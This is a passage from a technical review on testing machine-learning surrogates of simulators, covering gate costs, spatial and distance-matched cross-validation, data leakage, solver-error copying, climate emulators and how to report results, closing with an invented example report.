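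The exception was the ball, which scored 0.44 with jumps of 16 steps and values of gravity and bounciness far from the training data. The score stayed near that level in a repeat with three random seeds. Most of the error came from miscounting wall collisions, and presumably the long jump and the two shorter ones often miscounted in the same way. The neighbouring results were weak too, at 0.59 for 32 steps and 0.55 for 64, compared with about 0.75 for familiar balls.

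Lakshmanan and Chopra also used the check to decide which runs to send to the exact solver. Sending the most doubtful quarter of them reduced the error by 43% to 52% on familiar test runs, and the combined system was still about three times as fast as the solver alone.

### When a gate saves time

Whether a gate saves time depends on what it costs and how many cases it sends back. Let one call of the exact solver cost 1. Every case pays the cost of the gate, $g$. A share $d$ then goes to the solver, and the rest go to the surrogate, which costs $r$ per case. The average cost is

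$$g + d + (1-d)\,r.$$

The gate saves time when this is less than 1, which rearranges to

$$g < (1-d)(1-r), \quad\text{or}\quad d < 1-\frac{g}{1-r}.$$

The saving on the cases that the surrogate handles has to exceed the cost of checking all of them. If the solver takes a share $f$ of the whole program's running time, the program's speedup is

$$S = \frac{1}{1-f\,[\,1-g-d-(1-d)\,r\,]}.$$

The share $f$ affects how much time the gate saves or loses, but not which of the two happens.

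Thümmler and Kuroda derived this condition and measured its terms for their neutrino surrogate, which had $r = 0.17$. Their gate measured how far each cell's state was from the training data. The last two rows of the table describe versions of the same gate that need less compute.

| Gate | Cost $g$ | Largest share $d$ that still saves time |
|---|---|---|
| As used in the simulation | 0.391 | 53% |
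| Faster compiler settings | 0.153 | 82% |
| Simplified distance formula | 0.016 | 98% |

In the simulation, the gate sent 96.8% to 99.7% of cells back to the exact solver, because the surrogate's own drift had moved nearly all of them away from the training data. At 96.8%, the average computing time per cell was 0.391 + 0.968 + 0.032 × 0.17, or about 1.36 times that of the solver alone. The whole program ran at 0.94 to 0.96 times its original speed. Even if the gate had taken no time to run, the program would have been only about 0.3% faster than the original.

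Using a better surrogate barely reduced the share of cells that the gate sent back. Thümmler and Kuroda compared two networks, one of which lasted four times as many steps as the other when run without a gate. The gate sent back 98.1% of cells with the better network and 99.7% with the worse one. An alarm based on disagreement between networks detected drifted states better, but it still sent back 94%.

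Stored rows would have given a much more optimistic forecast. If a gate with the same running times sent back 1% of cells in an offline test, the formula would predict that the program runs about 8% faster. Thümmler and Kuroda also underestimated $g$ at first because they timed the gate in a separate small program with faster compiler settings, where $g$ was 0.031, compared with 0.391 in the simulation. Both $g$ and $d$ therefore have to be measured by running the gate where it will be used.

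For the gates that did save time, $d$ was much lower. Lakshmanan and Chopra set their threshold so that a quarter of the validation runs went back to the solver, and the share will stay near a quarter only if new runs resemble the validation runs. Each run needs one long jump and two short ones, so with a network 26 to 72 times as fast as the solver, the combined speedup should be between 2.7 and 3.4, consistent with the threefold speedup they report. For the fusion surrogate on new plasma shapes, the alarms and the network take almost no time compared with the physics code, so sending back 22.7% of cases should make screening about 4.4 times as fast.

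The neutrino gate was also poor at detecting the errors that mattered most, the small ones that accumulate over thousands of steps. Its ROC-AUC was 0.996 for large errors, but only 0.66 when small errors were included. It could therefore prevent crashes while the density at the centre of the star still drifted by a fifth.

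## When does a deployment-like test mislead?

Random splits often overstate a surrogate's accuracy, but a stricter test can also overstate or understate it. The test that gives the worst score is therefore not always the most reliable. The best evidence comes from ecology, where researchers have argued for years about how to test maps.

### The dispute over maps

Ecologists map forest biomass (the mass of living wood per hectare) by measuring a limited number of field plots, training a model to predict the measurements from satellite and climate data, and applying the model to every cell of a grid. The model substitutes for field surveys that nobody can afford. Neighbouring plots resemble each other, much as rows from one device do.

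*Spatial validation reveals poor predictive performance of large-scale ecological mapping models* used an inventory of 11.8 million trees in central Africa. A random forest seemed to explain more than half of the variation in biomass on a random split, but it explained almost none when the test plots were far from the training plots.

Results like this led many ecologists to adopt spatial cross-validation, which holds out whole areas of land for testing, sometimes with a buffer strip around them that is used for neither training nor testing. Mahoney, Johnson and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the Performance of Spatial Cross-Validation Approaches*, tried it on 100 simulated landscapes. A random forest trained on one landscape had an average RMSE of 0.715 on the other 99. Random cross-validation within the training landscape gave an estimate of only 0.440, while leaving out clusters of neighbouring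 cells gave 0.743, averaged over all the settings they tried.

*Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy* (Wadoux, Heuvelink and colleagues, 2021) compared random and spatial cross-validation on simulated maps of Amazon biomass. It confirmed that random cross-validation is too optimistic when the plots are clustered. But when the plots were spread randomly over the area, spatial cross-validation greatly overestimated the error, because it made the model predict far from any plot, while almost every cell of the real map had a plot nearby.

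They recommend a probability sample instead, in which the mapmakers pick test sites at random across the mapped area, with known probabilities, and measure there. Because the selection is random, the errors at those sites give an unbiased estimate of the whole map's error, regardless of the model or how correlated the data are.

The two simulations differ mainly in what they count as the true error. Mahoney and colleagues use the error on a new landscape, while Wadoux and colleagues use the error over the same map. A model can map the Amazon well and fail in the Congo, so both sides can be right, as Rolf (2023) argues in *Evaluation Challenges for Geospatial ML*.

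The usual reply to Wadoux and colleagues is that probability samples are rare. Researchers often build global datasets by merging existing surveys, which cluster around research sites. ISRIC, a soil research institute where one of the paper's co-authors works, acknowledges that cost and other obstacles can rule out probability sampling. People who build surrogates of simulators can often get a probability sample more easily than mapmakers, by drawing configurations at random from those they expect to use and running the simulator on them.

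### Why strict splits can overstate the error

Leaving out a block can remove part of the input range from the training data. Roberts (2017) recommends block cross-validation but warns that it can force a model to extrapolate and so overstate the model's interpolation error. In the invented droplet table, the orifices are 75, 100, 150 and 175 µm wide. Holding out device D tests whether a surrogate trained on orifices up to 150 µm can predict for 175 µm. This test is too hard if the laboratory's next device will have a 160 µm orifice, because that width lies between those of C and D.

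A strict split also leaves less data for training. Mahoney and colleagues found that splitting a landscape into only two clusters overestimated the error. *Geospatial embeddings detect old-growth forests but buffered spatial validation narrows their advantage* (2026) describes a control for this effect:

1. Remove all training parcels of forest within a set distance of the test area, and retrain the model.
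2. Retrain it again after removing the same number of parcels at random.
3. Compare the two errors, and repeat for distances from 0 to 30 km.

If both errors rise equally, the smaller training set caused the rise. Only the difference between the two errors measures how much the nearby parcels helped.

Some tests that look strict underestimate the error. Mahoney and colleagues also left out one cell at a time with a buffer around it. Even when the buffer's radius was almost half the width of the landscape, the estimated error was 0.524, far below 0.715. Part of the reason may be that this test averages the RMSEs of single cells. The RMSE of a single cell is its absolute error, and an average of absolute errors is never larger than the RMSE of all the cells together.

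### Matching the distances

A newer approach makes the test as hard as the intended use. Meyer, Milà and colleagues (2024), in *The CAST Package for Training and Assessment of Spatial Prediction Models*, describe a method called nearest neighbour distance matching. Its version for large datasets works as follows:

1. For every place where the model will predict, find the distance to the nearest training point.
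2. Group the training points into clusters, and merge the clusters into a fixed number of folds. Do this many times with different numbers of clusters.
3. For each candidate set of folds, find the distance from every held-out point to the nearest point still in training.
4. Choose the folds whose distances are distributed most like those in step 1.

Step 4 measures similarity with the Wasserstein distance, the area between the two cumulative distribution curves. It equals the average amount the values in one distribution would have to shift to match the other.

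Suppose someone has measured the soil along a 14 km road at kilometres 1, 2, 3, 11, 12 and 13, and wants predictions at the other whole kilometres from 0 to 14. Of those nine places, four are 1 km from the nearest measurement, two are 2 km away, two are 3 km away and one is 4 km away.

| Folds | Distances in the test (km) | Wasserstein distance (km) |
|---|---|---|
| Each point alone | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.0 |
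| {1, 2, 3} and {11, 12, 13} | 8, 8, 9, 9, 10, 10 | 7.0 |
| {1, 2}, {3, 11} and {12, 13} | 1, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2 | 0.67 |

Leaving out single points makes the test too easy, and leaving out a whole end of the road makes it much too hard. The third set of folds is the closest match, but it has no distances of 3 or 4 km, so it probably understates the error in the middle of the road.

The folds can differ greatly in size, so Meyer and colleagues recommend pooling all predictions before calculating a score. A surrogate builder could apply the method to a list of planned devices by measuring distances between inputs instead of places. The alternative, which *Aligning Validation with Deployment in Spatial Prediction* (2026) calls target-weighted cross-validation, is to keep the folds and give more weight to the errors that resemble those in use.

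Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer (2026), in *Moving Beyond Spatial and Random Cross-Validation in Environmental Modelling*, repeated the Amazon simulation 100 times with each of four arrangements of plots: random, biased towards some areas, clustered, and confined to a different region from the one they mapped. Distance matching estimated the error reliably in the first three. In the fourth, every kind of cross-validation underestimated the error, including spatial blocking, which had overestimated it for random plots.

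Distance had little to do with this last failure, since spatial blocks and distance matching both reproduced the distances in use much better than random folds did. The new region had combinations of climate and vegetation absent from the training data, so no split of the old plots could test them. Linnenbrink and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the error only for the "area of applicability", the cells whose inputs are no more unusual than those tested in cross-validation. Within that area, the estimates came closer to the true error. Random cross-validation gives a high accuracy, but its area of applicability is much smaller.

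### How many configurations are enough?

Holding out whole configurations leaves few independent tests. Suppose a laboratory holds out ten configurations and the surrogate fails on none of them. If it fails on a fraction $p$ of all configurations, the chance of seeing no failures is $(1-p)^{10}$, which equals 5% when $p$ is about 0.26. The laboratory can therefore be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 26%. A fault that affects one configuration in ten would go unnoticed with probability $0.9^{10}$, or 35%.

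| Configurations tested, with no failures | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Chance of missing a fault in 10% of configurations |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 59% |
| 10 | 26% | 35% |
| 20 | 14% | 12% |
| 30 | 10% | 4% |
| 59 | 5% | 0.2% |

These numbers assume that the tested configurations are a random sample of those in use.

A small test can also make a good surrogate look bad. A surrogate that fails on 1% of configurations has about a 10% chance of failing at least once in a test of ten configurations. One failure in ten is compatible with failure rates from about 0.5% to 39%.

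*KinyaMed* (Bayizere, 2026) shows how a large test set can hide this problem. The project aimed to sort patients' messages in Kinyarwanda, the main language of Rwanda, by urgency. A program generated the data by adding different greetings, time expressions and closing lines to a small number of written sentences. The test set had 17,942 rows but only nine distinct sentences, four of them critical. If the model misclassifies one critical sentence, the share of critical cases it detects falls by about 25 percentage points.

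Bayizere calculated how many independent critical sentences a test needs to show with 95% confidence that this share is above 91%. If the true share is 95%, a test with 365 sentences has an 80% chance of showing it. If it is 93%, the test needs 1,535 sentences. The project's acceptance check therefore counts sentences instead of rows, and it does not score this test set.

### Grouping by the wrong key

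An earlier version of Bayizere's dataset had a million rows in four languages, made from 184 phrases. Bayizere split it once by phrase and once by a broader grouping called "family", and presented the results as two levels of difficulty. But the phrase determined the correct answer, and all 114,321 test rows in the family split used a phrase that was also in the training data.

The two checks people looked at passed, because no test row was identical to a training row and no family was on both sides of the split. The program that made the split also recorded the 100% overlap in phrases, but nobody read that entry.

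For the second version, Bayizere grouped rows by phrase and put phrases together if one contained the other. This still missed many related phrases. Most medical complaints had one phrasing for patients ("I have a fever and a rash") and another for relatives ("my child has a fever and a rash"). In 60 of 61 complaints with both, the two phrasings were in different groups, so one could be in training and the other in the test. (Bayizere marks this count as not reproducible, because no published script computes it.)

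Comparing the text could not have fixed this, because the two Kinyarwanda phrasings of the fever example have a word overlap of 0.40 and the near-duplicate check requires 0.85. Only the record of who wrote which phrase for which complaint links them. Bayizere now uses that record to keep both phrasings together, which leaves fewer independent groups for testing.

Simulation data can have similar hidden links, for example when several runs start from the same saved state but have different run numbers. Before trusting a split, it helps to list every column or record that might identify related rows, and count how many test rows share a value with the training data. Some shared values are harmless. For example, new devices may use the same oil as old ones. A split can also hold out too much. If the model will be used on new devices from the same laboratory, holding out all of that laboratory's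 earlier devices makes the test harder than the intended use.

### Copying the solver's mistakes

When a surrogate replaces a simulator, the reference answers in the test usually come from that simulator. Most simulators solve equations approximately on a grid, which introduces errors. Held-out runs contain the same kinds of error as the training runs, so a surrogate that has learned those errors scores better than one that has learned the exact physics.

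*The Symbol of the Surrogate* (Patel, 2026) measured the different errors that two standard solvers make on the equation $u_t + u_x = 0$, which describes a wave that travels at constant speed without changing shape. At Patel's settings, the upwind method shrinks a wave four grid cells long to 71% of its previous height at every step. The Crank–Nicolson method keeps the height but moves the wave at only 62% of the correct speed.

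To find out which errors a surrogate has learned, Patel gives it a single small sine wave, runs it for one step, and divides the wave's Fourier coefficient in the output by its coefficient in the input. The result is a complex number $\hat{G}$. Its size shows how much the wave shrank, and its angle shows how far the wave moved. Formulas give the same number for the exact solution ($G_{\text{exact}}$) and for the solver ($G_{\text{solver}}$), so Patel can calculate where the surrogate lies between them:

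$$\alpha = \frac{\mathrm{Re}\left[(\hat{G}-G_{\text{exact}})\,\overline{(G_{\text{solver}}-G_{\text{exact}})}\right]}{|G_{\text{solver}}-G_{\text{exact}}|^2}$$

The bar denotes the complex conjugate. $\alpha$ is 1 if the surrogate behaves like the solver and 0 if it has none of the solver's error. For example, a surrogate of the upwind method that shrinks the four-cell wave to 97% of its height, without shifting it, has an $\alpha$ of 0.03/0.29, or about 0.1.

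The surrogates had copied their solvers almost perfectly. Averaged over the shorter waves, the upwind method and the network trained on its output both left 0.395 of the wave height. The Crank–Nicolson method and its network both delayed these waves by 0.824 radians. In both cases $\alpha$ was 1.000.

A large $\alpha$ from one solver would not be enough evidence of copying, because neural networks tend to blur short waves whatever they are trained on, and blurring looks like the upwind error. Patel therefore trained identical networks on the two solvers. Blurring cannot delay a wave, so it doesn't explain the Crank–Nicolson result. Subtracting the two networks' results also removes most of their shared blurring, and the remaining difference was at least 99.9% of what perfect copying would produce. A second type of network gave the same results, even though it learned the exact solution almost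 perfectly from exact data.

Patel tested the method only on one-dimensional problems, and most simulators have no exact solution to compare with. For Burgers' equation, which is harder, Patel used a more accurate solver as the reference, and the networks were 5 and 27 times closer to their own solvers than to the reference. In long runs, the networks' own smoothing hid the solver's errors. A small $\alpha$ doesn't guarantee accuracy. Further training on 25 exact examples reduced $\alpha$ from 1 to about 0, but the error against the exact solution stayed near the lowest level this type of network could reach.

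Copying the solver is harmless if the user only wants the solver's answers faster, but it is a problem when someone uses a held-out score as evidence that the surrogate predicts the real wave.

### Climate emulators in a warmer world

Some climate emulators replace the whole atmospheric model, whereas the networks in the Kaggle competition replaced only the cloud calculations. *AI Climate Emulators Reproduce Their Parents' Temperature Extremes but Lose Land Memory* (2026) reports that these emulators now run stably for decades when given sea surface temperatures. These runs are closed-loop tests, but they usually cover the climate of recent decades, while people want to use the emulators to predict a warmer climate.

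*AIMIP Phase 1* (Henn, Bretherton and colleagues, 2026) compared several emulators under common rules. Each was trained on historical records and then simulated the atmosphere from 1979 to 2024, given observed sea surface temperatures. *A Comparison of Uncertainty in AI and Dynamical Climate Ensembles* (2026) describes two stricter tests in the same project. One keeps the last ten years out of training, and the other warms the sea surface uniformly by 2 or 4 K.

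The emulators reproduced the historical climate about as well as a conventional physical model, although some underestimated the warming trend. Their predictions diverged in the out-of-sample tests, so they can't all be right, but the historical record has no observations of an ocean 4 K warmer to check them against.

Some emulators match the historical record for the wrong reasons. *Benchmarking AIMIP models over the satellite era* (2026) examined eight emulators whose only external inputs were sea surface temperature and sea ice. Most of them correctly simulated the cooling of the stratosphere over time, even though its main causes, greenhouse gases and ozone loss, were not among their inputs. The emulators have presumably learned that warmer oceans and a colder stratosphere occur together, which need not hold in every future scenario. Another emulator reproduced a regular cycle of stratospheric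 winds, but only during the years it was trained on.

*Paleoclimate Boundary Conditions as an Out-of-Sample Test for the Forced Response* (2026) tested an ocean emulator by running it under the conditions of 6,000 years ago and comparing it with a physical model. The emulator captured the large-scale patterns and the seasons but had trouble with deep-ocean processes. Further training that lowered its mean squared error did not always improve its results for the ancient climate. The test was fairly mild because the researchers chose a period whose conditions lie mostly within the range of the training data.

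Stanley-Clamp, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *No Epoch Like the Present*, use the seasons as a substitute for climate change. They train a model on one season and test it on the others. Some seasons are harder to predict than others, so a higher error in summer does not prove that a model trained on winter has failed. To allow for this, they divide its error in summer by the error of the same type of model trained on summer. If the two errors are 2.0 and 1.6, the ratio is 1.25, meaning that training on a different season raised the error by 25%.

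They trained 336 cloud emulators this way, including the five leading Kaggle designs, and the ratio tended to rise as the test season differed more from the training season. To check whether seasons are a good substitute for long-term climate change, they trained up to 200 small networks per region to predict monthly rainfall. In three of four regions, the networks that performed best on a new season also performed best when trained on 1979–1988 and tested on 2019–2025. This check covers only one simple task and the warming that has already happened.

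The ratio can also favour a poor model. Stanley-Clamp and colleagues compared several neural networks for sunlight and heat radiation at the surface with a simple physical formula that has only 38 adjustable parameters. The formula had the best ratio but was the least accurate on the season it was trained on. A network with separate parts for clear and cloudy skies had a better ratio than the other networks and was much more accurate than the formula on familiar data.

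## How should results be reported across protocols?

A random split can overstate a surrogate's accuracy and a strict split can understate it, so an error figure means little unless readers know which test produced it and what the surrogate is for. Researchers have written less about reporting than about the tests. Dhar and colleagues reviewed 257 papers on evaluation methods, and only 24 deal with reporting. According to those papers, a score alone doesn't show how much tuning was done, how the scoring worked or which cases the model got wrong.

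The experiments described so far suggest six things to report.

| What to report | Mistake it prevents |
|---|---|
| The unit held out, and the intended use | Applying a score for known devices to a new device |
| The random-split score next to a deployment-like score | Taking interpolation between neighbouring rows for general accuracy |
| The error on each configuration, including the worst | Missing one unusable configuration behind a good average |
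| The number of configurations and of training runs | Counting 1,000 rows from five devices as 1,000 independent tests, or trusting a lucky seed |
| The share of test rows with a near-copy in training | Taking a memorised answer for a prediction |
| A simple baseline on the same split | Crediting a complex model with what a straight line could do |

### The name of a split is not enough

*Data Processing for Offline Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (Mancino, Di Fazio and colleagues, 2026) surveys 517 papers on programs that predict what a user will want to buy or watch. It finds that splits with similar names can be different experiments. For a "random hold-out", some researchers shuffle all purchases together, so a user may have none left in training, while others shuffle each user's purchases separately.

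"Leave-one-out" usually means holding out one purchase per user and having the model rank it among other items. Researchers decide separately whether those items are the whole catalogue or a small sample. A random ranking puts the held-out item in the top ten 10% of the time with 100 candidates, but 0.1% of the time with 10,000.

Data preparation adds more unreported differences. In 429 combinations of paper and dataset, researchers dropped both users and items with few records, but almost none reported whether they repeated the filtering. Dropping rare users can push an item below the threshold, so one pass and repeated passes can produce different datasets. Mancino and colleagues conclude that a score describes a model and a protocol together.

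"Leave-one-device-out" is just as ambiguous for a surrogate, because in the invented droplet table holding out device C tests interpolation and holding out device D tests extrapolation. A report should therefore name the columns that define a group, the groups held out and the rows used to train the model.

These details are hard to recover later. The archived logs of Platte and colleagues do not record which phone and which person they held out in their second mine. For one set of 282 repeated trainings in the first mine, they could no longer tell what the validation data had been, so they refused to treat its high scores as evidence about new people. They also found that two old analysis notebooks had multiplied some scores by 0.8 or 0.7 for no stated reason, and they undid the multiplication.

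Zhang found a problem of this kind in the droplet work. The original developers trained their deployed model on all 932 rows, including the 64 from other publications. Its error on those 64 rows is 0.3%, compared with 11% for a model trained without them. Testing the deployed model on the "external" rows would therefore give an excellent score that would not measure its accuracy on new devices.

### Random and stricter scores side by side

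Platte and colleagues still report results on the random split, but they label them an upper bound on precision and don't allow any decision to use a model to rest on them. Next to these results, they always report the overlap between neighbouring windows, which was as high as 99.86%.

The label "upper bound" suits a random-split score when the model will be used with new phones and new people. It doesn't always hold, because a random split can overestimate the error for known configurations. The report should state which use the bound applies to.

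Xiao, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *Protocol-Sensitive Evaluation of Log Anomaly Detection*, show how much readers can learn from seeing results under both protocols alongside a baseline. Their models rank sessions in computer system logs by how suspicious they look. One dataset, from a file storage system, has 575,061 sessions but only 589 distinct patterns of event counts. After a random split, 99.95% of the test sessions had a pattern that also occurred in training. The stricter test kept all sessions with the same pattern on the same side of the split.

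The table gives average precision, which is 1 when every anomaly ranks above every normal session. A random ordering would score about 0.03 on the full dataset. The last column also gives the standard deviation over five splits.

| Model | Random split | New patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on event counts | 0.991 | 0.867 ± 0.103 |
| Random forest on event counts | 1.000 | 0.743 ± 0.227 |
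| Logistic regression on message wording | 0.982 | 0.725 ± 0.174 |
| Gradient boosting on event counts | 0.999 | 0.692 ± 0.175 |
| Recurrent neural network on event order | 0.999 | 0.627 ± 0.210 |
| Gradient boosting on message wording | 1.000 | 0.624 ± 0.235 |

The simplest model, logistic regression on event counts, moved from fifth place to first. Its lead over the random forest is 0.124, about half the random forest's standard deviation, so the order in the last column is uncertain. The fall in every score is much clearer. Part of the spread comes from the test sets, where the share of anomalies ranged from 2.5% to 7.0%.

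Xiao and colleagues propose four fields to print beside such scores:

- For a random split, the share of test patterns that also occur in training.
- For a split by time, the state of the preprocessing at the cut-off and the score for at least one neighbouring period. On logs from a supercomputer, gradient boosting on wording beat gradient boosting on counts in three test periods out of four. In the earliest period it lost, by 0.838 to 0.902.
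- For a model moved to another system, the text that went into building its inputs. Access to unlabelled messages from the new system raised average precision from 0.191 to 0.325 in one direction, although both figures varied widely between runs.
- The share of anomalies that a limited review would catch, with the spread between runs. For the model with that access, checking the top 5% of windows caught 15.7% of the anomalies on average, with a standard deviation of 6 percentage points.

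All four carry over to surrogates. As with the text, information about the test devices can leak into a surrogate's inputs if they are scaled by averages that include those devices. The review budget corresponds to the few designs a laboratory can afford to build.

### Averages over training runs

An average over seeds can hide how often training fails. Platte and colleagues trained one setting 77 times. In 34 runs the network collapsed and predicted the same place for every window, and in the other 43 its precision ranged from 0.067 to 0.746. The mean was 0.325, far above the chance level of 0.011 by a standard significance test. But a team that trained this network once would have had a 44% chance of getting a collapsed model.

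They therefore judge a setting by its 5% quantile, the score that only one training run in twenty falls below. For the collapsing setting, it was 0.0003. A setting qualifies if its quantile is more than a chosen multiple of chance, such as 5 or 10 times. For the return visit to the mine, they added a limit on how often the network may output places that are no longer accessible.

A cautious estimate of the 5% quantile requires 59 training runs, because the lowest of 59 scores lies below the true quantile with 95% confidence. Likewise, it takes 59 configurations without a failure to show a failure rate below 5%. For the study, 59 runs would have taken 22 hours of GPU time, less than 1% of the total. Someone whose surrogate takes long to train may manage only five runs, and should then report all five scores.

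### Who could see the answers

A held-out test loses value if the researchers have already seen its results and adjusted the model, the threshold or the choice of metric. Readers can't tell from a score whether this happened, so Zhang gives each result one of five grades. Several of the grades rely on hashing, which computes a short fingerprint of a file. If the file is changed later, its fingerprint changes too.

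| Grade | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Sealed | A program separates the test labels before any analysis and reveals them once |
| Pre-registered | The researcher fixes and hashes hypotheses, thresholds and decision rules before downloading the data |
| Frozen protocol | The researcher hashes protocol and code before the run, then repeats the run and gets identical files |
| Post hoc | The labels are already known, but the researcher fixes the protocol before a single run |
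| Retrospective | The researcher makes every choice with the labels available |

The test on the surfactant Triton X-100 was both sealed and pre-registered. It went as follows:

1. Zhang wrote and hashed the protocol before downloading the table.
2. A program split the 468 rows into 381 rows with labels for development, 87 rows with inputs only, and a separate file with the 87 missing labels.
3. The surrogate trained on the 381 rows and predicted the 87 diameters.
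4. Zhang hashed the predictions, together with the rankings for a design search.
5. A program opened the label file once and computed the scores listed in the protocol.

In the last step, the program computed the scores but crashed while saving them because some unanswered search queries had undefined values. Zhang wrote a second program that checked all the hashes, recomputed the same scores and saved the undefined values as blanks. The surrogate failed the test. The paper reports the crash and the second run, and does not call the test a flawless one-time reveal.

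Sealing the test answers prevents tuning to them, but the passing threshold can still be poorly chosen. Zhang set the passing error at 11.4%, the error of a physics formula on a random split, which is the kind of test criticised in the paper. Readers also have to trust that the seal held, because the table was public and Zhang kept the only record of who looked at it.

A result's grade doesn't depend on its prominence. The comparison between random splits and other publications, which motivates Zhang's paper, is retrospective because Zhang had inspected the 64 external rows during a pilot. The replays of 107 groups have frozen protocols, so nobody could adjust the rules after seeing the outcome of a run, but many labels were already known when Zhang wrote the rules.

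### Four claims and four tests

Ezaki and colleagues match each claim about a surrogate to the test that could support it. In their experiments, 17 language-model agents move around a circle. At each step, every agent reads a description of the others' positions and chooses to advance, stay or move back. A run of 100 steps takes 1,700 calls to the language model, so the researchers fitted surrogates that predict the probability of each action.

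They fitted one surrogate for each of three descriptions of the agents' positions. The "moments" description has six summary numbers. The other two give the share of agents in each of 24 sectors, labelled by the sectors' centres or by their boundaries. A surrogate had to pass each test before moving to the next, which took more computation.

| Claim | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The measured responses are repeatable | Train on one batch of answers and predict a second batch for the same states | Served to choose the type of model |
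| The surrogate predicts new states of the kind it trained on | Hold out whole states | All three surrogates passed |
| The training data cover the states a live population reaches | Compare those states with their nearest training states | Only the moments surrogate went on |
| The surrogate can replace the language model in a live population | Predict new runs with the language model | Moments surrogate only: better than its first version on average, but not on every outcome |

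Two surrogates that had looked good failed the third test. For the version with sector boundaries, every state from a live population had an exact match in the training data, so an alarm based on distance would not have flagged any of them. But for 64% of the states with 16 other agents, the language model had given clearly different answers to the nearest training states. Only 5% of those states had adequate support. For the version with sector centres, none of the 36 states in the final check had adequate support.

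When Ezaki and colleagues restricted the comparison to states with 16 other agents, a model that always predicted the average response was the worst on held-out states like those used in training but the best on states like those in a live population. This is a further reason for caution about the version with centres.

Replaying states from live populations revealed a fault in the moments surrogate too. It gave agents a 4% to 24% chance of staying put in cases where the language model always moved. They corrected this, froze the new version and compared both versions with 44 new runs, which took 55,600 calls. The error in the share of agents that moved fell by 0.057 on average, and the error in the final degree of alignment by 0.013, both on a scale from 0 to 1. These are improvements over a faulty version and don't establish that the surrogate can replace the language model.

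### When a result expires

A correctly measured score can stop applying, most often because someone retrains the model. A test of one fitted model holds only for that model, so the champion audit has to start again after each training. A spread over many seeds describes the training recipe, so it still holds when someone trains again with the same recipe and data.

A software update can have the same effect as a new seed. Zhang traced a difference between two versions of the droplet surrogate to a changed default value in the gradient boosting library. The new default changed the error on random splits by 0.02 percentage points and the error on data from other publications by 0.44 points.

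Results also stop applying when the conditions of use change. When Platte and colleagues returned to the silver mine, more than half of the classes were out of reach, so the original score no longer described any task there. The true system can also change without notice if someone else owns it. Ezaki and colleagues measured a language model in July and again in September under the same name, and they cannot rule out that the provider changed it in between. Their error bars do not account for future updates.

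A sealed test set can be used for a blind test only once. Zhang designed a second droplet model after the labels for Triton X-100 were known, and acknowledges that any claim to have tested this model blind would need a dataset nobody has inspected.

For these reasons, a list of conditions is more useful than an expiry date. It can specify the model file, simulator version, input range and search size.

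### An example report

Everything in this example is invented. The surrogate replaces a simulator that calculates how much hotter a metal cooling plate gets than the surrounding air. Errors are mean absolute percentage errors, averaged over five training runs.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Intended use | Rank 200 new plate designs, then simulate the top one before building it |
| Data | 40 plates with 25 operating points each; 30 plates for development and 10, drawn at random from the planned range of designs, for the final test |
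| Unit held out | The plate; two file names for the same plate count as one |
| Near-copies | Random split: every test row has rows from the same plate in training. Final test: none |
| Random split, development plates | 2.1% (linear regression: 6.0%) |
| Ten new plates, average | 6.7% (linear regression: 7.9%) |
| Ten new plates, one by one | 3.1, 3.6, 4.0, 4.4, 4.9, 5.3, 5.8, 6.3, 8.1 and 21.6% |
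| Worst new plate | 21.6%, the plate with the narrowest channels (linear regression's worst: 14.2%) |
| Training runs | Five seeds, with averages on the new plates from 6.4% to 7.1% |
| Rehearsed searches | 60 searches of 200 new designs with the released model; in two, the top plate ran more than 10% hotter than predicted |
| Not tested | Use inside a controller; comparison with real plates |
| Evidence grade | New plates: sealed. Searches: pre-registered. Random split: retrospective |
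| Expires | With retraining (for the searches), a new simulator version, channels outside 0.4–2.0 mm, or searches of more than 200 designs |

The report permits these claims:

- On a new plate from the planned range, the average error is about 7%, with a standard error of 1.7 percentage points. That is about three times the random-split error.
- The surrogate was more accurate than linear regression on average over the ten new plates, although its worst error was larger.
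- With 95% confidence, at most about 10% of searches of this size will end with a plate that runs more than 10% hotter than predicted.

It does not permit these:

- "The surrogate is accurate to 2%." This holds only for further operating points on plates it has trained on.
- "The surrogate works on any new plate." One plate in ten had an error above 10%, and the true share of such plates could be as high as 39%.
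- "The search finds the best of the 200 designs." The rehearsals checked the prediction for the winner and never simulated the designs that lost.
- "The surrogate can control the coolant flow." Nobody has run it on its own outputs.
- "Real plates will stay within 7% of the prediction." The reference values came from the simulator, which has errors of its own.
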